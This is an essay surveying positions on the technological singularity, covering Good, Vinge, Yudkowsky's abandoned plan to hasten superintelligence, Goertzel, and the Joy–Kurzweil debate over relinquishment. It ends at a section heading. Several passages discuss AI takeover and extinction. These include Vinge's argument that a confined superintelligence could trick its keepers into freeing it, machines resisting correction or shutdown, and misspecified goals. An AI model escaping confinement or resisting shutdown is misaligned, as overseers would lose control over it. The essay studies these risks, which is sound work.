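# Should the Technological Singularity Be Pursued, Prevented or Accepted? The Positions of Those Who Expect It

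## What the singularity is, and the three questions that divide those who expect it

The technological singularity is the point at which superhuman intelligence makes technological change too fast and too deep for people to foresee. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Some of those who expect the singularity hope it will end disease and poverty, some fear it will end humanity, and many think both are possible.

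People use the word "singularity" in several ways. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. To see how the strict sense could work, suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor that thinks twice as fast, and each successor does the same. The next design takes one year, the one after that six months, and 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. Physical limits rule out the infinity, but Chalmers notes that human brains probably work nowhere near those limits, so the process could go a very long way before reaching them. He places the core sense between these two, as an intelligence explosion in which machines build more intelligent machines,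 whether or not anything becomes infinite.

Superintelligence is an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Chalmers suggests it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. Human engineers might in principle build a superintelligence slowly without this process, but the classic argument for a singularity relies on it.

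### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, made that argument more than once. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that engineers who could give a machine a small lizard's potential for intelligence could probably, for many times the money, give one a baby's potential, and for a little more, that of the baby Isaac Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

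The version that people still quote is more compact. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
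4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then designing it took no more than human ability. The machine is a better designer than any human, so it can make something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to whatever it makes.

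Critics can object that there may be no single thing called intelligence to measure and compare across systems. Chalmers answers that a narrower ability would do, such as the ability to do science, so long as it can amplify itself and brings other important abilities along with it. Critics can also object that the gains might run into limits of resources or of intelligence itself, or that a machine or society able to build something more intelligent might not do so. Because of this last possibility, Chalmers concludes only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers gives disasters, disinclination and active prevention as examples. Someone can therefore accept every step of Good's reasoning and still hold that people could decide against creating superintelligence.

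The documentary maker James Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good's passage usually leave out his proviso about docility, and Chalmers is one of those who do. The proviso is a large condition because the ultraintelligent machine itself would have to explain to people how to control it, and they would need some reason to trust the explanation before they had that control. Researchers now call the underlying problem alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend.

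Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat reads this as a response to the dangers of the time, especially the nuclear arms race, which Good thought only better thinking could solve. Late in life Good changed his mind. In a biographical note he wrote in 1998 to accompany an award from a computing society, he suspected that "survival" should now be "extinction". He thought people were "lemmings" and that international competition meant they could not prevent the machines from taking over. Barrat later obtained a copy of the note from Good's former assistant.

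### Vinge's answer to whether it can be avoided

Vinge had put the same weight on competition five years earlier. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. To avoid a forecast that always stays thirty years off, Vinge added dates: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it:

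- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge argued for this unpredictability by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and human models of the future would no longer be useful.

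Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. A minority at a 1992 workshop had conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could have left the hardware of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, progress in hardware might level off and no machine would ever wake up. But if the singularity could happen, Vinge argued, people could not prevent it, even if every government in the world was terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge based this argument on incentives and gave no history of failed bans. The only prohibition he mentioned comes from a novel. His argument also assumes that there will always be someone the law does not reach, which people who want a ban dispute.

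Vinge was also sceptical of the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine the machine. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results. Later writers call this an existential risk, a term that also covers the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

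Vinge argued that nobody could prevent or confine the singularity, but that small actions could still influence it and people were free to set the initial conditions. He explored doing this through intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through networks and interfaces instead of building a separate mind. He thought amplification was very likely easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems for humans, and that it would let people take part in the change. His suggested projects included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, portable access to networks, and direct links between nerves and silicon. He did not want funding for AI research to be cut.

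Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was clearly safer, but by the end of the essay he admitted that he could not. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and humans carry an evolutionary inheritance of deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack. He still preferred amplification, but claimed only that it deserved attention and might give people more options.

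### Who counts as a singularitarian, and who as an advocate

In 1991, Mark Potts, an extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity, whether or not they act on that belief. The extropians were a movement that hoped to overcome human limits, including death, through technology.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI theorist with a plan to hasten the singularity, redefined a singularitarian in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Believing it possible or probable was no longer enough. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, he had asked Potts for ownership of the word and received it.

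The word "Singularitarian" soon took on a broader meaning. Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and he applied the word to anyone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life", which doesn't require joining anything. *Singularitarianism* records that others went on to use it for anyone who predicts a singularity at all, which is close to Potts's original meaning. It also reports that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

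The label is therefore a poor guide to what a person wants. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, written by someone whose business card says "singularitarian", holds that AI as capable as humans in all areas could arrive within a few decades, that people would find it very hard to control, and that the results could be profoundly good or deeply harmful. Many people share these beliefs but would reject the label. A more useful category is the advocate, meaning anyone who takes the event seriously and mostly wants some version of it eventually, under whatever name. This includes people who would halt AI development for decades but would like to see superintelligence built safely afterwards. It excludes those who think superhuman machines are impossible.

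### The three questions

People have reason to choose an attitude toward the singularity even without a firm date for it. As of December 2026, Vinge's window has four years left, closing in 2030. Chalmers was more cautious in 2010. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He argued that even a small chance of a singularity is reason enough to ask whether people can influence how it turns out.

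The academic John Danaher made an earlier attempt to map the possible attitudes in *The Singularity* (2012), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He broke the subject into three theses. The explosion thesis holds that each AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. The unfriendliness thesis holds that any AI above human level is highly likely to have goals, or to act in ways, that conflict with human goals. The inevitability thesis holds that the creation of such an unfriendly AI is unavoidable. Danaher treated each thesis as one point on a scale and drew conclusions from the combinations. Someone who accepts all three in their strong forms should expect catastrophe. Someone who thinks unfriendly AI is likely, but that researchers can avoid it by guiding development toward a friendly kind, has grounds for cautious optimism. Anyone who thinks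 intelligence leads to good conduct should want more intelligence as quickly as possible. Danaher put the probability of AI above human level at about 0.75. He was most pessimistic about inevitability because, like Vinge, he thought people tend to build what is feasible and gives them an advantage.

The scheme needs two changes to compare advocates. They all take the explosion seriously, or at least the arrival of machines well above human level, so the scheme can drop that thesis. Danaher's scale of inevitability needs splitting in two, because people could avoid unfriendly AI either by building no advanced AI or by building a friendly one, and a person may think one of these feasible and the other hopeless. Three questions remain: is the singularity good, can people stop it, and can they steer it?

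People's views on whether the singularity would be good depend partly on how they expect superintelligent machines to treat people and partly on whose good they count. Two people with the same forecast can disagree because one is thinking of patients alive today, whom a faster arrival might cure, and the other of everyone who might ever live. Whether people can stop the singularity depends largely on politics, including rivalry between states and firms and what an agreement could enforce. Steering it includes alignment, but also choosing what to build first, who builds it and how fast. Vinge's case for amplification, for example, was about what should come first.

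| Attitude | Is it good? | Can people stop it? | Can people steer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing: hasten it | Yes, and delay is costly | Perhaps, but they should not | Well enough, or it needs little steering |
| Managing: build it, but steer or time it | If people handle it well | Not reliably, or only at too high a price | Yes, with effort |
| Preventing: stop it for a period or for good | Not as things stand | Yes, if governments act together | Not yet, or not well enough |
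| Accepting: treat it as settled and adjust | Any answer | No | Hardly |

Good appears in two rows of this table because his view changed. In 1965 he supported pursuing the singularity on the condition that the machine be docile. By 1998 he expected extinction and saw no way to stop it, which places him among those who accept the singularity, though he did not welcome it. Vinge also thought the singularity was unstoppable, but he is listed under managing because he believed people could still influence how it began.

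Most of these answers come in degrees, so they do not by themselves determine a person's attitude to the singularity. Two people may agree that alignment is possible but unfinished and that a halt is possible but fragile, yet disagree about whether the halt will last until the alignment work is done. The one who expects it to collapse before then will want to manage the singularity, while the one who expects it to hold will want to prevent it, at least for now.

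## Yudkowsky's plan to hasten the singularity, and why he gave it up

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager when he decided to spend his life bringing about the singularity. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post from 1998, he recalled taking Vinge's *True Names* out of the library and reading that the world would "pass beyond our understanding". A few months after reading it, he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In *Sites*, the mailing-list post announcing the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) gave its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He had a detailed plan and an institute to carry it out by 2000, but within three years he no longer believed the premise that had made haste look safe.

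### The argument for speed

Yudkowsky's early case for speed had three premises:

1. People are dying now. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky put the toll at 150,000 a day. A delay would condemn many living people to death from old age, and he wanted his own four grandparents to live to see the singularity.
2. Humanity cannot stay as it is. Sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can only influence which comes first.
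3. A superintelligence would work out what is right and do it.

If all three are true, there is no reason to wait. More people would die during any delay, and there would be more time for someone to build the superweapon. There would also be no point in spending years on the machine's values, since it would find better ones than its makers could.

The superweapon Yudkowsky had in mind was nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by about 2010, and estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for the copying of human minds into computers. AI would then come ten years after nanotechnology unless someone sped it up, so he set a target of 2010 for AI and preferred 2005. He expected military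 powers to rush nanotechnology into use for blackmail or attack, and thought nanoweapons lacked the limitations that had made nuclear war unlikely. He called the dates best guesses and admitted that he found it hard to picture how the war would unfold.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky rejected the alternative of campaigning to slow nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for laws against AI. Some of his fellow enthusiasts believed that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that AI would exterminate humanity. If each side tried to suppress the other's technology, he thought, both would lose. He also doubted that he knew enough to choose between the two, since AI hardware might need nanotechnology.

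### Why he thought a superintelligence would be good

The third premise began as a belief about intelligence in general. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls that his parents told him as a child that experience mattered more than intelligence, and that he concluded people who said such things did not understand intelligence. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and humans, unlike chimpanzees, can follow the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation. It seemed obvious to him that a superintelligence would be even more moral than humans.

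In 1997 Yudkowsky tried to turn this into a proof, which he reconstructs from memory in a 2008 post, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, roughly as follows. Either some outcomes really are better than others or none are. If none are, every action has the same value, so this possibility makes no difference when comparing actions and can be ignored. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed to discover what that meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for humans, and people should build a mind that can solve it. It is no objection that the machine might wipe out humanity, because if doing so is right, there is nothing to object to, and if nothing is right, building the machine is not wrong either.

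The philosopher Nick Bostrom challenged the premise in December 1998, and Yudkowsky (1998) answered him point by point. Bostrom noted that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognize good and bad, but he questioned whether it would be motivated to act on that knowledge. He wanted builders to give superintelligences strong moral drives, preferably ones that placed great value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as time allowed.

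Yudkowsky called building values into the machine "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that the builders might choose the wrong values, or values that conflicted. A machine told to preserve humans would need a definition of "human", and a rigid one could keep people alive forever in misery. As the machine grew more intelligent, any error in its starting values would either cancel out or get worse, and if it got worse, nobody could predict the result. He preferred to program the machine to look for correct answers rather than give it particular ones. He gave built-in values a 1% chance of leading to paradise rather than extermination. He thought that delaying the singularity always did harm, though how much depended on the circumstances.

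Much of that reply holds up well, as researchers still worry about badly specified values and about small errors that grow as a system becomes more capable. But leaving the values out helps only if a mind without them will arrive at the right ones, and Bostrom had questioned that claim.

### What the Principles asked of adherents

*The Singularitarian Principles* turned the case for speed into a code for a movement. The first four of its nine principles define a singularitarian, and a person could reject any of the other five and still be one.

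| Principle | What it asked of a singularitarian |
|---|---|
| Singularity | Let the prospect of minds greater than human shape one's thinking |
| Activism | Look for ways to bring the singularity about, and create them if there are none |
| Ultratechnology | Treat it as a natural event that technology causes, and keep religion out of the engineering |
| Globalism | Be willing to share whatever fate the rest of humanity meets |
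| Apotheosis | Hope for endless growth for every human being, while accepting that it may be impossible |
| Solidarity | Treat the singularity as a goal all of humanity can share |
| Intelligence | Put good reasoning above any ideology, including this one |
| Independence | Pursue the goal without needing anyone's permission or help |
| Nonsuppression | Do not try to stop other people's technologies by force of law or sabotage |

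Globalism ruled out the private singularity, in which someone hopes to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind. A singularitarian could still believe that the singularity would exterminate humanity, provided they expected to die too. Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky wrote that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would kill them all, creating one might still be a goal they could share. Dying to create something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

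### The institute's first plans

*The Plan to Singularity* describes how a small group could start the process with very little money. The goal was to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and passes human level through recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky was encouraged by Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had performed well at tasks as different as playing games and designing circuits. He regarded it as the only real attempt so far at an artificial mind.

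The plan had four main stages:

1. Volunteers and a few paid programmers write an open-source framework for AI, called Aicore, and a new programming language, called Flare.
2. Companies adopt the framework because it makes software cheaper to write and debug, and an industry grows up around it.
3. A research project uses the industry's improvements to build the seed AI.
4. The project runs the final version, the "Last Program", on rented supercomputers, until the AI has improved itself enough to "decide what to do next".

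The project would need about $100,000 to begin, and $300,000 available to last three years. Yudkowsky expected opposition. If governments restricted AI research, the project could move to Australia or China, or go underground with anonymous contributors. If nanotechnology arrived before AI, survivors might live in space stations, and a crude seed AI designed in advance could run on the far faster computers that nanotechnology made possible.

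The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in July 2000 to speed up the development of AI, with money from donors Brian and Sabine Atkins. It soon dropped much of the plan. In a note added to the document, Yudkowsky explained that a better understanding of seed AI might let a private team build one with fewer resources. The institute no longer intended to work in the open, and it might not need an AI industry.

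### How the third premise failed

The April 2001 revision of the *Principles* shows Yudkowsky's views partway through the change. He wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical". He now marked this as "probably true", and marked as "unknown" whether super-ethical conduct would look like kindness to humans. He had also begun to plan for the possibility that there was no objective morality for a machine to discover, in which case its programmers would have to supply its aims. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to the 2008 posts, dates the whole change to roughly 2000–2003, with the last and most drastic part in 2003. Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

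In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky traces his main error to his use of the word "should". He had imagined that moral truths move any mind that understands them. He had then assumed, without noticing, that whatever moved an arbitrary mind this way would be what people mean by "right". The 1997 dilemma depends on this, since it covers only two cases, one where nothing is right and one where the machine does what is right. It leaves out the case where some things, including human lives, matter a great deal and the machine understands this but does something else.

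*No Universally Compelling Arguments*, another of his 2008 posts, argues that such a machine is possible. A mind is a physical system. Suppose one contains a transistor that puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts some persuasive argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical system with an extra part that reverses the output at that moment. So any argument that persuades one mind, including an argument about morality, would fail to persuade some other possible mind.

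That shows only that an indifferent superintelligence could exist, not that people are likely to build one. Some philosophers also still defend something close to the original premise. They hold that there are objective facts about what is worth pursuing, and that a mind that fails to respond to them is to that extent irrational. On this view, a person who did not mind agony on Tuesdays would be making a mistake, and a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would notice that it was making one too. But they assume that a mind good at prediction and planning must also be rational in the sense of caring about the right things. A machine can be dangerous if it is only good at prediction and planning, and Bostrom's distinction between knowing what is good and being moved by it still holds.

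Even people who reject Yudkowsky's later warnings often accept that AIs are not "automatically nice". The economist Caplan (2016) agreed at once when he replied to a list of claims that Yudkowsky had asked him to deny, though he found the rest of that item too full of jargon to judge.

In 1997 Yudkowsky knew that his concepts of intelligence and morality were vague, but with so many lives at stake he thought he had to proceed at full speed with the best ones he had. In 2008 he held that a best guess is good enough to guide further thinking but not to build a superintelligence on, because even if the urgency is real, it does not make a mistaken design work.

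### Friendly AI, and the move from code to theory

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to have good aims and to keep them as it improves itself. This is a managing position, because he still wanted a superintelligence and still thought it could end most human suffering, but he no longer counted being first to build just any superintelligence as success.

In 2001 Yudkowsky still wanted a Friendly AI to equal or exceed humans at moral philosophy, so that it would not be limited to the kind of altruism its programmers happened to favour. But he now thought the programmers had to make it care about getting moral questions right.

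A dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard shows why he thought this was hard. Hibbard had proposed that a machine could learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and take that happiness as its goal. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories* (2008), that a system better than humans at recognizing expressions would not be fooled by tiny smiley faces. That is a fair point about recognition, but Yudkowsky was worried about what goal the machine would learn. Many goals fit the same training examples and lead to different actions only in situations the examples did not cover, and a superintelligence can create such situations.

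On this view, the institute had little reason to rush into writing code, since a seed AI would be dangerous until its makers knew what aims to give it and how to make them last. From 2005 it worked in Silicon Valley on identifying and managing the risks of AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, which is nearly the opposite of hastening one. Its research became largely mathematical. In *Corrigibility* (2015), for example, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to design a machine that would not resist attempts to correct it or shut it down.

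### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer and former director of research at the institute, thought it had become too cautious. In October 2010 he published a blog post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The scary idea was that anyone who builds advanced AI without first proving it safe will very likely cause human extinction. Goertzel complained that he could not find a clear written argument for this, so he assembled one from conversations and answered it.

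The argument he assembled starts from the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans. Goertzel agreed, but replied that people would build AIs for human purposes and teach them in human surroundings, rather than pick minds at random. The next claim is that human values are so fragile that an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. Goertzel doubted this because human values have changed a great deal over time. He accepted that an AI might at some point improve itself very fast, but expected a period before that in which researchers could study less capable AIs. He recommended building such systems and experimenting on their ethics as well as their intelligence, because he did not think theory alone would solve the problem.

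The reply to the point about random minds is that builders with good intentions can still give a machine the wrong goal. Hibbard's machine would have had such builders, and its goal would have been close to a good one. A small program that is very good at improving itself might pass through the period of study too quickly for anyone to learn much, and in a race that program would finish first. The experiments are also poor evidence about a strong system, since a weak one may behave well because it has no power to do otherwise.

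Goertzel does not defend the premise Yudkowsky abandoned, that intelligence brings benevolence. If it did, nobody would need to teach an AI ethics or run experiments on it. He disagreed with the institute about the words "highly likely" and about whether people can learn to make AI safe by trial and error. Good theory would help whether or not they can, but only someone who expects no second chance has to finish it before building anything.

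### What is left of the case for speed

Without the third premise, the daily deaths still count in favour of speed, but only to the extent that a superintelligence would save people. They must also be weighed against other considerations, as Bostrom later did with explicit arithmetic.

Yudkowsky's forecast of a race with other technologies was wrong, since 2010 passed with neither a seed AI nor a nanotechnological war. Someone could repair the premise by replacing nanoweapons with engineered diseases. A more serious problem is that his reason for wanting superintelligence to come first, that intelligence "can have conscience" and a weapon cannot, repeats the third premise. Without that premise, a superintelligence is also a possible superweapon, and building it first may only change which technology kills people.

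A formula in *The Plan to Singularity* makes the change easy to see. To value an action, Yudkowsky explained, a planner can take each possible future, multiply its value by the probability it would have after that action, and add up the results. He never did the arithmetic himself, and relied on rules of thumb that he had derived from the formula. He treated the singularity as a single good outcome, and wrote that he didn't think "we can afford to be picky" about which kind people got. Once good aims are in doubt, that outcome has to be split in two, and the chance of a good one is

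P(superintelligence comes before another catastrophe) × P(it has good aims, given that it comes first).

While the chance of good aims was taken to be 1, only speed mattered. Once it is less than 1, hurrying raises the chance of coming first but may lower the chance of good aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rushed project has a 90% chance of coming first and a 10% chance of having good aims, while a careful one has a 70% chance of coming first and a 50% chance of good aims. The rushed project then has a 9% chance of success and the careful one 35%. With different numbers, rushing could still be the better choice, particularly if some other catastrophe were close or if extra time did little to improve the machine's aims.

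Working slowly also does not help if a rival that has not solved the problem can finish first. Someone would have to slow the rival down, and Nonsuppression forbade that. Yudkowsky had justified the rule partly by saying that he could not presume to know better than the people developing "dangerous" technologies. He eventually decided that he did know better about superintelligence. His institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international ban.

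## Two early proposals to hold it back: Joy's relinquishment and Goertzel's AI nanny

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a well-known software engineer, called for relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up the development of a technology judged too dangerous. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had helped to found, and he made the proposal in a Wired article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). That same year, Yudkowsky told singularitarians not to suppress other people's technologies. Eleven years later, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) suggested building a machine to hold the singularity back, because he doubted that people could restrain themselves as Joy wanted. He made this suggestion even though he had recently accused Yudkowsky's institute of too much caution.

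### Why self-replication worried Joy more than nuclear weapons

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. Progress in molecular electronics then convinced him that computers could keep improving until 2030, when they would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough power to build an intelligent robot, and that such a robot could soon make improved copies of itself.

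Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, while a microbe or tiny machine that copies itself goes on multiplying after its maker has lost control. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that fifty doublings would turn one such machine into about a thousand trillion, which he thought might take ninety minutes. Joy also pointed out that nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas someone using the new technologies might need only knowledge, which is easy to copy. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were doing most of the work, and each small advance made sense on its own, so it would not be obvious which one to refuse.

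The argument fits engineered diseases best, since microbes already copy themselves. It fits nanotechnology less well, because the key breakthrough Joy thought quite likely within twenty years had not happened by the end of 2020. It fits AI only in part, because the most capable systems of 2026 need large data centres with many scarce chips, so they are more like a nuclear bomb project than something a lone expert could build from knowledge alone.

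Joy had another worry about AI that did not depend on copying. It came from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which Kurzweil had quoted. Kaczynski argued that people might let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until society was so complex that nobody could safely switch them off. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning.

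### What Joy wanted people to give up

Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. People could settle space, but most would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Or they could build shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system that Drexler had proposed to protect living things from runaway replicators. Joy answered that such a shield might attack what it was meant to protect. He expected defences against all three technologies to come too late or to be as dangerous as the threat. That left relinquishment, which meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

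Joy never listed which kinds of knowledge people should stop pursuing. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, was probably a good thing if developed carefully, so he did not want to end all genetic engineering. He hoped humanity would first agree on what it wanted and then decide what to give up.

Joy's model was the United States' unilateral renunciation of biological weapons. They took great effort to develop but were easy to copy, so American research could end up arming terrorists and hostile states. A treaty against them followed in 1972. The same reasoning applies to any weapon that is hard to invent and easy to copy, but it is much weaker for a technology that also cures diseases and makes its owners rich. The precedent was also less encouraging than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a vast biological weapons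 programme.

Joy knew checking compliance would be harder than it had been with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure radioactivity and detect bomb tests, and in 1945 military nuclear work was fairly easy to distinguish from civilian work. But a laboratory that edits genes to cause a disease looks much like one that edits them to treat it. He therefore wanted inspections of computer networks as well as buildings, on an unprecedented scale, with new protection for trade secrets so that companies would accept them. He also wanted scientists and engineers to take an oath like the one doctors take, and to report violations even if they would suffer seriously for it. Joy expected people to resist the loss of privacy.

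Joy did not explain what would happen to a country that refused. His own account of the Baruch Plan shows how much this matters. The United States proposed this plan for international control of atomic weapons to the United Nations in 1946, when it was the only country that had them, and it still failed. Joy's proposal would have needed the agreement of many more governments and thousands of companies.

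### Kurzweil's case against a broad ban

Kurzweil shared most of Joy's forecast and often defended it against people who thought the technologies involved were impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) rejected relinquishment, and he expanded his reply in his 2005 book.

He started from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology progresses exponentially, as biological evolution did before it. He estimated that the pace of progress doubles about every ten years, so the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He would get roughly that figure by counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460.

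The historian Michael Bess objects in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that exponential growth cannot last in practice. He takes literally Kurzweil's remark that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years and then the same again in seven, and argues that this soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, progress would become infinite in 2028, which would be a singularity in Chalmers's strict sense. But if the pace doubles every decade, the later intervals shrink more slowly and progress stays finite, as Kurzweil expected. Bess's practical point still stands, because the "law" is a trend drawn through past inventions and could be interrupted. There is also no agreed way to measure a year's worth of progress.

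Kurzweil's claim that the progress comes from many separate projects matters more to the dispute with Joy. Nanotechnology is where the general trend toward smaller parts leads, so there is no single programme to cancel. He concluded in the 2005 book that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop all this progress. He thought even that would fail to make people safe, because the work would go underground and responsible researchers would lack the tools to develop defences. This objection is serious where the work needs little equipment, but much weaker where it needs a chip factory, which is hard to hide.

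Kurzweil also pointed to the harm a ban would do, asking whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that bioengineered treatments had been cancelled because somebody might misuse the same techniques. In the book he estimated that each year of delay in heart disease treatments leads to a million deaths in the United States alone. Joy had already acknowledged these benefits but argued that people should not pursue near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction.

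Kurzweil offered the computer virus, which also copies itself, as evidence that defences can keep up. Programmers had built an effective defence against viruses with hardly any regulation, and he put the damage at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that this helped his case, because more people are willing to release a virus that won't kill and fewer people work hard to stop it. But programmers built that defence by responding to one attack after another and learning from many failures, which nobody can do with a replicator that might kill everyone on its first release.

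Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that people could choose what to relinquish. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes his argument that people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge new inventions in advance. But Joy's proposal requires a less demanding judgement, because a government can decide that a self-copying pathogen is too dangerous without working out the net value of biotechnology.

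### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil accepted relinquishment "at the right level", and thought that he and Joy disagreed only about how broad it should be. His own version, fine-grained relinquishment, would give up particular dangerous designs but not the whole field. One example was a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. It came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Another example was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which each machine must fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so the server's operators can stop the copying. Kurzweil also proposed oversight by regulators, surveillance by law enforcement and, in the 2005 book, short moratoriums on specific work. Biologists had adopted such a moratorium in the 1970s,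 when they halted some gene-splicing experiments for ten months while they agreed on safety rules.

These measures mostly prevent accidents. Kurzweil acknowledged in the book that a determined attacker could remove the protections, and he wanted defensive research to stay ahead of attackers. He also made an exception to the Foresight rule for the machines defending the planet, which he expected would eventually have to copy themselves too. This brings back Joy's worry that a shield could attack what it was meant to protect.

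Fine-grained relinquishment also has little to offer against superintelligence. A server can withhold instructions from a simple machine, but Kurzweil expected an intelligent one to find a way around such barriers. He proposed developing AI through many small steps in an open market, and promoting tolerance and respect for knowledge in the society that builds it. He expected AI to share people's values because it would become part of their bodies and brains. He conceded that the strategy was vague. Hibbard (2005) complained in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* that the book described defences against engineered diseases and nanotechnology in detail but did not adequately address the threat from AI.

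### More's reply, and the value of survival

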